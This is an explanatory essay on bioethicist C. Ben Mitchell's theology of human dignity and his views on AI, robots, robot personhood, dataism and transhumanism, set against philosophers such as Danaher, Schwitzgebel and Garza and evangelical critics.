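# C. Ben Mitchell on artificial intelligence, robots and human dignity

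## Who is C. Ben Mitchell, and what does he think a human being is?

C. Ben Mitchell is an American moral philosopher and bioethicist who has spent about four decades advising Southern Baptists, members of the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, on the ethics of medicine and technology. Most of his work concerns medical subjects such as abortion, euthanasia, cloning and genetic testing. He has discussed artificial intelligence and robots since 2000, usually for a paragraph or two in an argument about biotechnology or digital media. He approaches them as he does a new drug or a genetic test, by asking what a human being is and how the technology will affect people.

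Mitchell earned a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Tennessee, with a concentration in medical ethics. According to Union University, the program included a year-long clinical residency. He taught at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary from 1997 to 1999 and then for a decade at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School near Chicago. From 2006 to 2008 he directed the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (CBHD), a Christian research center based there. In 2009 he moved to Union University in Jackson, Tennessee, where he held a chair of moral philosophy and served three years as provost. He also edited the Christian bioethics journal *Ethics & Medicine* for more than twenty years, and a 1996 issue already lists him as editor.

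He retired from full-time work at Union on July 31, 2020, partly to care for his father. At the time he told Baptist Press, the Southern Baptist news service, that he saw himself as a "translator" who explained subjects like human genetics to pastors and church members. Union's most recent biography, from 2022 or later, calls him semi-retired. He remains an affiliate professor of bioethics at Trinity and a fellow of the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the denomination's public policy body.

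### His texts on AI, robots and the remaking of human beings

- Spring 2000: Mitchell (2000), in *Finding a Prophetic Voice in the Biotech Century*, wrote for a seminary journal about the church's part in debates over biotechnology.
- About July 2000: in CBHD's *Bioethics in the New Millennium* he asks whether a supercomputer could count as human. The essay carries no date, but its subtitle matches a talk that the CBHD conference program lists for Saturday, July 22, which points to 2000.
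- 2003: Kilner and Mitchell (2003), in *Does God need our help?*, treated cloning and assisted suicide. From that book Mitchell and Kilner (2003), in *Remaking Humans*, adapted an essay against transhumanism, the movement to take human beings beyond their present biological limits by technology.
- January 2004: he discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement with Tennant (2004), in *Define 'Better'*.
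- Spring 2005: Mitchell (2005), in *Emerging Bioethics Challenges*, spoke in Dallas on life extension, personhood and transhumanism.
- Fall 2006: he published "Why the Biotech Future Needs the Church", an article that Tenth Presbyterian Church's *The Singularity* cites as a source.
- 2007: Mitchell, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Biotechnology and the Human Good*, assessed biotechnology at book length.
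- June 2008: CBHD's *The Challenges of Biotechnology* (2008) reprinted an interview with *Trinity Magazine* in which he considered AI systems and robots as possible candidates for personhood.
- 2016: Mitchell (2016), in *Christians & Digital Media*, gave his fullest account of human beings and technology.
- March 2017: he delivered the Norton Lectures at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, on which Sanders (2017), in *Mitchell: Tech recasting 'what it means to be human'*, reported.
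- April 2019: he signed a statement of principles on AI that the ERLC released with more than sixty signatures. Christianity Today (2019) covered the launch. The wording is the statement's and not his own.
- 2021: he published *How Do We Live in a Digital World*.

Eight of these twelve entries date from 2000 to 2008, and all twelve precede the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Union's biography mentions no later book on the subject, and the one book it announces is on medical ethics. Mitchell may have written shorter pieces since, but none of his known writings on the subject discuss today's conversational systems or software agents. The thinking machines they do discuss are mostly ones that other people have predicted, such as the "superintelligent robot" imagined by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

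AI was never Mitchell's specialty. At the July 2000 conference, another speaker, Mitchell Wilkes, gave the talk on artificial life and intelligence. According to the contents listed by Powell's, Robert K. Garcia wrote the chapter on AI and personhood in the related book *Cutting-Edge Bioethics*, and Mitchell wrote the one on ethical challenges. Mitchell's examples have dated a good deal, but his account of the human being has dated less because it depends very little on what machines can do.

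### Beginning with the human being in medicine

In a 2005 talk at Criswell College in Dallas, Mitchell applied this method to the treatment of patients. According to the Southern Baptist Texan's *Bio-engineering crafting brave new world*, he believed that the ethics of treating patients has to begin from an account of what a human being is. The reporter does not quote him on this point, but the cases Mitchell gave the audience support the reporter's summary.

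One of them was Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder whose symptoms typically appear between the ages of 40 and 50 and lead to an early death. A genetic test can reveal it decades earlier, when doctors can do nothing about it, a situation Mitchell called a "diagnostic therapy gap". Would a healthy 25-year-old, or the parents of a two-year-old, want to know? A better test would not settle whether the knowledge is good for the person who receives it. Mitchell also asked whether a child's sex is a gift or something parents may choose, and what "till death do us part" would mean to a couple who might live another 450 years. Even complete medical facts would not answer these questions, because they depend on what sort of life suits a human being. The newspaper reports his questions more fully than his answers.

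The Southern Baptist Texan's two stories on the conference give the dates as May 6 and 7 but omit the year. CBHD's records show that it was 2005. The recording of Mitchell's address is dated April 29, 2005, a week earlier than the Texan's dates, and the program, CBHD's *Cutting Edge Bioethics* (2005), lists the same speakers in the same city. The physician Robert Orr, not Mitchell, brought up AI at the conference. In the Texan's *Medical ethics education has moved from etiquette lectures to weightier issues*, Orr names artificial intelligence and artificial life among the developments that force the question of what it means to be human.

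### The image of God, the incarnation and personalism

Mitchell's account of what a human being is begins with the image of God. The phrase comes from Genesis, the first book of the Bible, in which God creates human beings in his own image and later gives this as the reason murder is wrong. Mitchell sees this image as the basis of human dignity, the worth that every human being has simply by being human.

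Theologians have long disagreed about what the image of God is. Some identify it with abilities that seem to set people apart, such as reason, free will or self-awareness. Mitchell thinks this is a serious mistake. "Image of God is a status of being that we hold," he told Tennant, and he called it ontological, meaning that it concerns what someone is rather than what they can do. Being somebody's daughter is a comparable status, since a woman does not earn it by skill and cannot lose it through illness. In the 2000 essay, which Baptist Press also ran, Mitchell ties the status to descent, writing that to be human is to be the offspring of human parents.

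He gives two reasons. First, the biblical passages that mention the image of God (he cites Genesis 1:27, 5:1 and 9:6) never break it down into parts. Second, any list of required abilities will leave some human beings out. A newborn cannot reason, and a patient in a persistent vegetative state has no self-awareness. Anyone who makes dignity depend on these abilities has therefore conceded that some human lives may not be worth living.

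The second reason is stronger, at least for anyone who already believes that newborns and such patients have full human dignity. The first is an argument from silence, and a critic could answer it with Genesis 1:28, which gives human beings the task of ruling over the animals. Some interpreters think the image of God consists in that task.

Mitchell's view of the body draws on the incarnation, the Christian doctrine that God became a bodily human being in Jesus of Nazareth, who was fully God and fully man. He reasons that if God took on flesh, and if Jesus rose from the dead in a body, then a body is part of being human and not just a container for the real person. He therefore rejects what he calls radical dualism, the view that a person is really a mind or soul that happens to use a body. He does not deny the soul, but he objects to treating any one part of a person as the whole. In CBHD's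 *Remaking Humans*, he and the theologian John Kilner describe human beings as combinations of "body, soul, and mind" and say that neither the brain nor the DNA fully contains the image of God.

Mitchell also calls himself a personalist, meaning someone who believes "that persons take priority over things". He spends one sentence of the 2016 essay on the idea and refers the reader to the sociologist Christian Smith's book *What Is a Person?* He uses the principle to rank goods, so if a device saves time but damages a marriage, the marriage counts for more. The principle alone doesn't establish who counts as a person. In the *Trinity Magazine* interview that CBHD reprinted, Mitchell says that for Christians every human being is a person, without having to meet any further criteria.

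In the 2016 essay, Mitchell describes himself as "neither a technological optimist nor a technological pessimist" but a critical realist, who thinks people should make informed judgments about technology. He credits the internet with helping protesters organize in the Arab Spring of 2011 and opening courses to millions of students. He also recalls his amazement, as a doctoral student in Tennessee, at chatting live on a screen with someone in Israel. But his warnings are longer and more impassioned than his praise, and are aimed mainly at people who adopt each new device without thinking about it.

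### Seven features of human beings

To judge a technology by whether it serves human flourishing, we have to know what flourishing is for creatures like us. Mitchell answers in the same essay with seven features, which he later calls "anthropological benchmarks" for deciding what to adopt. These features describe what is good for beings who have dignity, while the image of God determines who has it. On his view, an infant who has never invented or chosen anything has full dignity. Mitchell does not draw this distinction himself, but without it his two accounts would conflict. He blurs it at one point by calling creativity an attribute that God shares with human beings, which sounds close to the theology of abilities he had criticized in 2000.

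Mitchell sees human beings as innovators. In Genesis, God puts Adam in a garden to work it and gives human beings dominion over living things, and the people in the stories that follow make tools, boats, weapons and cities. Mitchell reads this as a tacit instruction to create technology and culture, so building a computer or a robot is not wrong in itself. He also lists "our own bodies" among the resources that people develop and improve. A transhumanist could say the same, but the later features of Mitchell's account explain why he does not embrace transhumanism.

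Mitchell also thinks human beings are social. In the creation story, God calls everything good except that the man is alone. Mitchell credits technology with helping people live together, through towns, sewers and telephones, and he judges a device by whether it still does so. His essay opens in a small-town restaurant, where a boy of ten or twelve eats a hamburger with one hand and uses his phone with the other for twenty minutes while his grandmother looks around for something to interest her.

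Of Mitchell's seven benchmarks, play gets the lightest argument. He observes that two people with a moment to spare will invent a game, and he borrows the philosopher Josef Pieper's claim that leisure is the basis of culture. On this view, good entertainment is rest for the soul. The benchmark applies to digital amusements that leave people more restless, and to screens that replace the unstructured play through which small children learn about shapes and sizes and how to use their hands.

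Mitchell rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops and spreads regardless of what anyone wants, because he holds that people make choices. He quotes the historian David Nye, who says that machines are "not like meteors" arriving from outside, because human beings decide to invent, sell and use them. People can and do reject some technologies. Mitchell concludes that "everyone has it now" is no reason to adopt a technology, and that those who adopt one must answer for the choice.

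Mitchell thinks desire is more fundamental than choice, because habits both express and train what a person loves. He relies here on Augustine, the fourth- and fifth-century theologian who understood sin as disordered love, which means wanting the wrong things, or good things in the wrong order. The Christian life consists in correcting these loves. Judging a technology therefore means considering the habits it forms as well as the tasks it performs. Mitchell cites an average of two hundred phone checks a day for American adults, and a phone checked that often is shaping what its owner wants.

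He bases his case for embodiment on the incarnation and on the verse in which God forms Adam from dust. He writes that being human means having a body from conception to death, and again for eternity after the resurrection. He relies on this benchmark more than on the other six. He uses it to judge "excarnation", a word he takes from the missiologist Michael Frost for living in ways that are less and less bodily and face to face. It also counts against any hope of perfecting people by leaving the body behind.

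Last, people are limited and fallen. They can be in only one place at a time, they cannot foresee every result of what they do, and they sometimes choose what harms them or others. Mitchell distinguishes these limits from sin, which calls for forgiveness, because being finite is part of being a creature and not God. He illustrates forgetting this with the Tower of Babel, the Genesis 11 story of people who build toward heaven to make a name for themselves, and compares it to present-day hopes of engineering away death and imperfection. The people behind any such project would have the same limited foresight and mixed motives as everyone else.

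## Could a robot or an AI system be a person on Mitchell's view?

On Mitchell's view, a robot or an AI system probably could not be a person, although he has never argued the point at length. He holds that every human being is a person, meaning a being with the highest moral standing, but this doesn't settle whether anything else could be one. Any answer about machines, including this one, has to be inferred from that principle together with what he says about the image of God and the body.

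ERLC lists Mitchell among the ethicists who signed the 2019 evangelical statement on AI, which is the closest he has come to a public position on this question. Each of the statement's twelve articles has an affirmation and a denial. In the first article, quoted in Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), the signers deny that technology should be assigned "a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". In the last, they deny that AI could ever match those who bear God's image in "worth, dignity, or value". Both denials concern human or equal worth, so a signer could still think that a robot had some lesser moral status and that its interests counted for its own sake, as many people think a dog's do.

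### From the image of God to the machine

Mitchell's reasons for signing are not on record, but his other work suggests an argument:

1. Human dignity rests on bearing God's image, which is a status and not a set of abilities.
2. Human beings bear that image as embodied creatures, born of human parents.
3. A robot or an AI system is an artifact that human beings have made, and it has no human parents.
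4. So a machine does not gain human dignity by performing well, however well it performs.

Mitchell explicitly holds the first two of these premises, but he does not draw the conclusion himself. He makes the point about parents in his 2000 essay. In his 2017 Norton Lectures he told students that "you were made embodied creatures in the image of God" and that people are "not just brains on sticks", as Southern Seminary (2017) reported. The premise about artifacts is hardly controversial, and it fits his 2016 essay, which calls human beings *Homo faber*, makers by nature.

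The conclusion is also narrow. It rules out a machine gaining human dignity through performance, but God might still give a machine the same status, or a machine might be a person of some other kind. Mitchell could answer that the Bible describes only human beings as made in God's image. That is an argument from silence, and a weak one, because Genesis was written long before robots existed.

### Abilities, bodies and angels

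AI systems already play games, write stories and choose between options, and they certainly have limits, so a capable machine might show more of Mitchell's seven human features than a newborn does. But even a machine with all seven would be no nearer to having dignity, because Mitchell uses the features as benchmarks for what is good for people, not as a test of personhood. This means nothing a machine ever does could count in its favor. Mitchell can accept that, since on his view nothing a human being fails to do counts against him or her.

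A robot is not a person on Mitchell's view because it has no human parents. Its body seems to give it a better claim than a program running on a distant server, but Mitchell uses "embodiment" to mean having a living human body, and he never suggests that just any body confers dignity.

Adam is an awkward exception to descent, though. In the verse Mitchell cites to show that people are bodily creatures, God forms Adam from dust, so the first human being had no human parents either. On this reading, the status originally comes from an act of God and passes on through birth, which raises the question of whether God could also give it to a robot. Mitchell's best answer is that Christians know about Adam from Genesis and have no comparable revelation about robots. This gives believers a reason not to treat a robot as Adam's equal, but it does not make it impossible for God to give a robot that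 status.

Christian theology also recognizes persons without human bodies, such as God and angels. Showing that a robot is not human therefore does not prove that it is not a person, and anyone defending Mitchell's position needs a further premise about who makes persons. God has no maker, and God made the angels, so neither is a precedent for a person built by engineers. Jacob Shatzer, a theologian at Union University, where Mitchell used to teach, takes roughly this line, describing personhood as a gift that people can acknowledge having received but cannot create. A critic will point out that, on this account, parents do not create their child's personhood either, yet the child has it. If God gives the gift through human reproduction, Shatzer and Mitchell need to explain why he would never give it through human engineering.

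Mitchell's own warnings make the premise about artifacts harder to use. In the 2016 essay he fears that genetic augmentation, AI and robotics will turn people into products, so that "the engineer may become the engineered". He plainly does not think that a genetically engineered child would have less dignity than other children. So being an artifact cannot be enough to rule out personhood. The inference holds only if an artifact also lacks human descent, and most of the disagreement with secular philosophers is about whether descent should matter so much.

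### What a dignity without abilities protects

On Mitchell's view, a woman with advanced dementia who no longer recognizes her children and cannot follow a conversation has the same dignity she had before she fell ill. Her nurses do not have to find some surviving ability to justify feeding her, washing her and speaking to her by name. The same holds for a newborn, who has not yet developed reason or self-awareness. If personhood required such abilities, the woman might no longer be a person, and a machine that converses fluently might have a better claim to personhood than she does.

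*Is AI a Threat to Personhood?*, an article from an American campaign group, turns this into an argument about machines, warning that if people can gain personhood through sentience or consciousness, they can also lose it. The worry is reasonable when a theory makes consciousness the only ground of personhood, but it does not apply when consciousness is one of several grounds, because the woman with dementia could keep her personhood on another. The best-known argument for giving robots moral status based on their behavior allows for other grounds.

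### Danaher on equivalent behavior

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, calls his theory ethical behaviorism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people agree has significant moral status, people should give the robot that status too. He thinks robots can meet this threshold, which he suspects is fairly low, so it can be right to grant them that status.

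Danaher allows that consciousness or the capacity for pain may be what ultimately matters, but he argues that nobody can observe another creature's pain directly. People infer it from behavior, in which he includes measurable brain activity. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running and jumping in the street. You stop believing him because you have seen more of his behavior, and Danaher thinks people would have to discover that a robot was only faking pain in the same way. If the robot's behavior were consistent with pain under every test, people would have no better evidence that it was faking.

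Mitchell has a good reply to part of this, because he does not infer human dignity from behavior. A nurse can know that her patient is human without testing the patient's mind, and people can check human descent, unlike consciousness or a soul. Danaher's complaint about hidden properties is therefore effective against a theist who identifies persons by their souls, but much less effective against one who identifies them by their human descent.

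One of Danaher's thought experiments is harder to answer. In it, you learn that your spouse of twenty years, who is as loving as ever, is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based biology. Danaher thinks it would be cruel to withdraw the moral status you had always granted your spouse, and most readers will agree. Mitchell could agree too, by saying that the alien is a person of another kind, as angels are. But he would then be relying on behavior to recognize a person who is not human, and he would have to explain why the same behavior is not evidence of personhood in a spouse made in a factory.

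Danaher claims only that equivalent behavior is sufficient for moral status, not that it is necessary. He considers opponents of abortion who think that belonging to the human species gives a fetus moral status, and he is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that this is an additional ground. The case for protecting newborns and dementia patients is strong, but it gives no reason to exclude robots, since one could give all these people the full protection Mitchell wants and still grant a robot moral status.

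### Is descent from human parents a relevant difference?

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue from fairness. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, they say, some relevant difference between the two must explain it. They argue that there could be AI systems that differ from human beings in no relevant respect, and that such systems would deserve similar consideration. They mean machines that reason as people do and can feel joy and suffering, and they make no such claim about existing ones. They assume that ASIMO, a small walking robot built by Honda, is no more conscious than a laptop.

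Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status. What a being is made of matters only if it affects how that being thinks, feels or relates to others. Mitchell would reject their premise that some possible AIs don't differ from human beings in any relevant way, because he thinks machines, unlike human beings, lack God's image. Schwitzgebel and Garza anticipate this answer and find it hard to assess, but they suspect that a God who ranked two psychologically and socially identical beings so differently "would be morally deficient". They also suggest that a God who cared enough to give human beings souls might give one to the right sort of machine.

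They concede that relationships such as parenthood and citizenship can affect moral status, and Mitchell's best response starts there. If bearing God's image is a standing before God, more like being someone's daughter than like being good at arithmetic, then it is at least the kind of thing that could affect moral status. But the effect of kinship seems more limited than Mitchell needs. If a girl is my daughter, I have special duties to her, but it doesn't follow that other girls should matter less to everyone else. The image of God would have to affect how all of us should treat its bearer, and only someone who already accepts Mitchell's theology has much reason to think it does.

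Their argument from gradual replacement supports the same point. Surgeons replace a small damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that does the same job, and she keeps her rights. If they could repeat this until nothing natural was left, she would be wholly artificial and still have her rights. Mitchell's account of status suggests that she would keep her dignity because she is still her parents' daughter, but that a duplicate built from scratch with the same thoughts and feelings would have none. He could avoid this odd result by denying that the woman survives the loss of her living body, and his emphasis on embodiment gives him some reason to do so.

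Schwitzgebel and Garza argue persuasively that making something does not by itself entitle the maker to treat it as he likes. They imagine an owner who built a robot with a full human range of thought and feeling for $1,000 and would now rather spend its $10 monthly upkeep on a magazine subscription. The robot owes him its existence, but children also owe their existence to their parents, and nobody thinks parents may kill a child because they would rather have a boat. If a machine did have moral status, its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger.

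Mitchell's followers could work with Schwitzgebel and Garza on how machines are designed. The two philosophers want engineers to build machines whose appearance matches their actual moral standing, because otherwise a passenger might rescue a pleading ASIMO robot while a human stranger drowns. Anyone who agrees with Mitchell that persons take priority over things should want the same.

### Evangelicals who disagree

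The 2019 statement soon drew criticism from within evangelicalism. S. Joshua Swamidass, a scientist who uses machine learning to study how drugs become toxic, wrote in the Wall Street Journal (2019) that most of the signers were pastors and theologians and that almost none had expertise in AI. He objected to their use of the phrase "God alone has the power to create life" because it seemed to him to make artificial minds either impossible or immoral. He pointed out that traditional theology uses the phrase to affirm God's providence, not to forbid having children or making new viruses in a laboratory. He would have preferred a list of questions, beginning with whether a computer can house a mind and how its builders would know. In *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he asks what an artificial mind would mean if one appeared.

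Swamidass also worried that the signers' insistence on human moral decisions would obstruct self-driving cars, which may have to choose between risks to passengers and pedestrians. In Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019), the software engineer Jonathan Bartlett replied that the statement's article concerns blame, and that programmers who decide in advance how a car should swerve are still responsible for the result. Bartlett reads the article better, because the signers welcome AI as an aid to moral decisions but deny that people can hand over their responsibility to it. He does not answer the question about artificial minds. He treats the statement as traditional theology about the natures of human beings and machines, but a new kind of machine might lead someone to ask whether the traditional categories cover every case.

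Moral agency is a poor guide to personhood on Mitchell's own terms. The signers call technology "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility". A newborn is also incapable of moral agency for now, but Mitchell does not think a newborn has any less dignity.

Some conservatives have wanted more theology. *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), which introduces a new evangelical statement called *Image and Artifact*, criticizes churches for responding to AI with alarm or enthusiasm while mostly neglecting the image of God, the soul and the limits of human making.

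Joshua K. Smith, a Southern Baptist pastor in Mississippi with a doctorate in theology, goes further than Swamidass and argues for a form of robot personhood. In a 2023 U.S. Catholic interview, *AI isn’t all doom and gloom, says this theologian*, he distinguishes legal from moral personhood. He expects robots to receive legal personhood, a limited set of rights or protections like those lawmakers can give a river to keep it clean. He holds that human beings have moral rights from birth, and he does not think a robot acquires them in the same way. He also says that AI will never be human.

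Smith's main reason for protecting robots is that mistreating them might harm people. According to Reader (2022), in *Review of ‘Robot Theology’*, Smith thinks social robots deserve moral consideration because the people who deal with them might suffer moral injury, whether or not the robots have any inner life. Kirkus Reviews quotes his description of legal personhood for robots as a "bulwark against dehumanization". Mitchell could accept legal personhood of this kind without changing his account of dignity, since it doesn't require any claim about what a robot is.

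Mitchell and Smith differ more deeply over the image of God. Reader reports that Smith regards human beings as unique in their function and not in their being, which is nearly the reverse of Mitchell's position. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also describes a general shift among theologians toward functional and relational readings of the image, partly under pressure from evolutionary and cognitive science. Functional readings are riskier for anyone who wants to exclude machines, because a machine might one day perform the function.

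Smith also distrusts how Christians use the doctrine. In *Are Robots Racist?*, he writes that hearing "Humans alone are made in the image of God" used against robot personhood reminds him of the arguments for racial separation he heard growing up in the South. The comparison is a fair warning that "they are not like us" easily becomes an excuse, but it does not refute Mitchell. His test of human parentage includes people of every race, and by that test the slaveholder is wrong.

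In *Robotic Persons V* (2022), a sympathetic blogger reviewing Smith's first book on the subject points out a gap in Smith's position. Smith wants sex robots to be able to refuse consent and is willing to call them moral agents without proof of consciousness, yet he denies that they could be real victims of abuse. He also argues that battlefield robots could never replace a soldier's moral judgment. The blogger argues that if it is as hard to tell who is conscious as Smith admits, Smith has no good ground for being sure that a robot cannot be wronged.

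## Does describing people as data processors threaten their dignity?

Describing people as data processors does not by itself lower their worth. On Mitchell's own account, nobody earns dignity by ability, so no discovery about how the brain works can take it away. His worry makes more sense as a prediction that people who see one another as data processors will treat one another worse or feel free to redesign one another. He offers little evidence for that prediction, though it could still be true.

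### From dataism to the engineered engineer

Mitchell found the idea in *Homo Deus* (2016), a book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari about where technology is taking humanity. Harari calls it dataism, the belief that everything, including people, is data processing. Mitchell quotes Harari's claim that "giraffes, tomatoes and human beings are just different methods of processing data", which he describes as the current scientific dogma. An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input into an output. Calling organisms algorithms means that a frog catching a fly and a woman deciding whom to marry are both following such steps, however complicated hers may be.

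Harari (2016) describes the practical consequences of Dataism in *The Rise of Data Religion*, the summary of a lecture he gave in Cambridge. Dataists believe that with enough biometric data and computing power, an outside algorithm could understand people better than they understand themselves. Authority would then pass from people to algorithms, and elections would become obsolete.

Mitchell moves from this description of people to the prospect of redesigning them. He quotes Harari's forecast that the main products of this century "will be bodies, brains and minds", and that people will alter one feature after another "until they will no longer be human". Much earlier in the essay, Mitchell himself warns that "the engineer may become the engineered".

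Put together, Mitchell's case is that people who regard an organism as an algorithm will regard it as something they can rewrite, and that once they have the tools they will rewrite human beings, at first in small ways such as better antidepressants. Because the engineers are human too, they will also become products of this engineering. Mitchell never sets out the steps this way. After his last quotation from Harari, he asks "What is happening to our humanity?" and turns to a Fisher-Price baby seat with an iPad holder.

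The argument that describing organisms as data processors leads to redesigning them is weak. A theory of how organisms work may help an engineer change them, but it gives her no reason to do so. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years without any theory of information, and a doctor can repair a gene without thinking that her patient is nothing but code.

Mitchell's slogan is more convincing as a point about human agency, and Harari makes a similar one. In *Week Three*, Chace explains that Harari distinguishes dataism from techno-humanism, the project of using technology to build a superior human being. Harari thinks techno-humanism is incoherent, because once people can redesign their own will, "we can always make it say something else". Suppose a man takes a drug that makes him want to work eighty hours a week. He can't then cite his love of work as the reason the drug was good for him.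 Mitchell treats dataism and techno-humanism as one, but his fear of redesign is about techno-humanism, which a person could support without believing that organisms are algorithms.

### What Harari and Hayles believe

Harari describes dataism without recommending it. "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good," he says in Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*. He allows that the supposed authority of algorithms may turn out to be a myth people choose to believe. When the interviewer suggests that success would destroy human autonomy and dignity, he calls that an open question.

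Harari's readers have some reason to be confused. A reviewer in Inference quotes "Organisms are algorithms" as Harari's own statement. Another, in Public Discourse, notes that he makes the quest for immortality sound inevitable, then calls his forecasts "a way of discussing our present choices." Harari seems to accept much of the biology behind dataism while withholding judgment on its values. Mitchell mostly treats him as a forecaster, which is fair.

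He is less fair to Katherine Hayles. Mitchell introduces her as a sociologist, though she is a literary scholar. He quotes her as writing that people can die out like the dinosaurs or hang on by becoming machines, and that in either case "the age of the human is drawing to a close". His quotation has an ellipsis after "In either case", where a writer reporting someone else's opinion would usually name that person, so the view may not be Hayles's own.

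Hayles is almost certainly summarizing the roboticist Hans Moravec and others like him. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Moravec foreseeing a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Hayles's own view is close to the opposite. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, Murphy's review of the book that Mitchell cites, quotes her nightmare of a culture whose members "regard their bodies as fashion accessories". She dreams instead of a culture that welcomes information technology but "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being", a view Mitchell could have quoted with approval.

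She also has an argument against dataism that his essay lacks. The engineer Claude Shannon measured the information in a message by how probable it was among the messages that someone might have sent. On that measure, news of a birth and news of a late train carry the same amount of information if they were equally likely. Hayles thinks Shannon was sensible to leave out meaning, given his purposes. But others came to think of information as something that could pass unchanged from a brain to a computer. In Metanexus' *H-*, she says that they "inappropriately applied" Shannon's idea to consciousness. Her argument does not prove that the brain is not a computer, but it does mean that nobody can conclude from Shannon's mathematics alone that a mind is only a pattern of data.

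Hayles agrees with Mitchell only in part, however. According to Weiss in *Posthuman Pleasures*, Hayles thinks that people have already become posthuman and that the open question is what kind of posthumans they will be. She defends the body but not a fixed human nature, while Mitchell wants to defend both.

### The Norton Lectures and the new Gnosticism

Mitchell took up the same themes in the Norton Lectures on March 1 and 2, 2017, titled "Homo Sapiens to Homo Deus: Technology as Mastery or Master?" He said that information technology, nanotechnology and biotechnology were tempting people to redefine what it means to be human. Southern Seminary reported that he traced this temptation to a kind of self-loathing, which he called "the lament of limitation". In his account, people resent being slow, forgetful and mortal, so they look to transhumanism, eugenics and robotics for a "techno-utopia".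 He urged students not to loathe their bodies or exchange them for "a new Gnosticism".

Gnosticism refers to a group of religious movements of the second and third centuries. Many Gnostics taught that a lesser god had made a flawed material world, and that salvation meant freeing a divine spark from the body through secret knowledge. Church leaders opposed them partly because a God who despised matter would hardly have become a man. Mitchell makes the same objection when he says people are not "brains on sticks".

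The charge fits Moravec well. As Weiss describes his proposal, a machine would transfer a mind into a computer layer by layer, and the person would survive because a person is a pattern, not the matter that carries it. Geraci and Robinson describe a similar dualism in Moravec's circle, where people feel alienated by slow learning and mortal bodies and hope to escape both by uploading their minds. But they trace the structure of this hope to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, including Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, rather than to the Gnostics. If they are right, advocates of uploading have borrowed from Mitchell's own tradition but left out the resurrection of the body.

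Dataism resembles Gnosticism less closely. Gnostics think that spirit is precious and matter is a prison, but someone who says that organisms are algorithms thinks that mind and body are both physical processes. A computational account can include hormones, hands and the gut as easily as the brain. Mitchell can therefore insist that human beings are embodied without rejecting computational accounts of the mind.

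### Excarnation

"Excarnation" originally meant stripping the flesh from a corpse before burial, as people did in Neolithic Britain. The philosopher Charles Taylor used it for the way Western Christianity moved from bodily ritual into the mind. Michael Frost extended it to everyday life in *Incarnate* (2014), and Mitchell quotes him at length. Frost's examples include calling a stranger a "friend" on Facebook, signing petitions without intending to get involved, and watching a pastor who appears only on a screen.

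The word describes a way of living, whereas dataism is a theory, and Mitchell does not show that either leads to the other. One of Frost's examples is churchgoers who drive their SUVs across town to worship in neighborhoods where they wouldn't want to live. People can do that without using a computer or believing that they are computers. Mitchell also quotes a survey in which 45 percent of teenagers said they sometimes got frustrated with friends who used their phones while they were together. That is some evidence that screens spoil time together, and perhaps also that teenagers still want their friends to be physically present.

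### Babel, healing and enhancement

Mitchell's comparison with the Tower of Babel relies on the writer Graham Houston, who identifies the tower with the ziggurats of ancient Mesopotamia. People built these from mud brick and tar because stone was scarce, and meant them as stairways to heaven. Houston sees both ingenuity and a wish to be independent of God in them. Mitchell lists chemotherapy, coronary bypass surgery and organ transplants, and then writes, "The tower grows taller." He calls these treatments lifesaving, so he can't mean they were wrong. But if they are part of the tower, the comparison doesn't help a doctor decide where to stop.

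He had been more careful in his 2004 interview on nanotechnology, where he told Tennant that he knew of no specific biblical prohibition on enhancing human beings, and that Babel "at least ought to give us pause". He instead drew the line between healing, which restores lost capacities, and enhancement, which improves "on the species, or on the statistical norm". Glasses are healing because they restore sight, while an implant that let someone see in the dark would presumably be enhancement.

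The line between healing and enhancement is useful in easy cases but hard to maintain in others. A child born blind has not lost her sight, so "restoration" has to mean giving her what human beings typically have. A vaccine puts people above that norm by giving them an immunity most would otherwise lack, yet few people think vaccines are suspect for that reason. Mitchell also says that healing restores "the original good God created". Many Christians believe there was no human death in that creation, so a drug that stopped aging might count as healing in this sense, even though it would take people far beyond what is typical for human beings. Mitchell could reply that only God can undo death, but then the limit on human authority rules out the drug, not the definition of healing.

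Mitchell's practical objections hold up better. He asks who is competent to say what a better human being is, and points out that improving one capacity may weaken another. He worries that the unenhanced will become second-class citizens, and that a mistake in altering genes could harm the next generation. He would put the needs of the poor and the sick ahead of any enhancement. Yet he does not think that every enhancement violates dignity, because he makes an exception for a soldier who volunteers, understands the consequences and receives a reversible alteration that his children cannot inherit. This exception depends on consent and the chance to undo a mistake, and a secular ethicist could accept both conditions.

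*Biotechnology and the Human Good*, which Mitchell wrote with a physician, a theologian and two other ethicists, places the argument in a broader context. According to its publisher, they regard human beings as accountable to one another, the world and God, not as autonomous. They see criticism of cybernetics, nanotechnology and genetics as stewardship, not hostility to science. In an endorsement, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner says they think only a theology of creation and redemption, not secular arguments, will restrain the enthusiasm for enhancement. If so, they can hardly expect to persuade transhumanists, because few share that theology.

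### The transhumanist reply

Transhumanists would say that Mitchell has their motives backwards. Max More, a leading member of the movement, calls death the greatest evil because it "obliterates the individual", in a passage that Hayles quotes in her Metanexus essay, and that doesn't sound like self-loathing. A woman who wants her husband to live to 150 with his mind intact wants this because she values him, not because she is ashamed of him. More would say that accepting his death at 80 as fitting for a creature shows less regard for him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Hayles also quotes, wants the technologies to be widely available and includes the study of their dangers in his definition of transhumanism.

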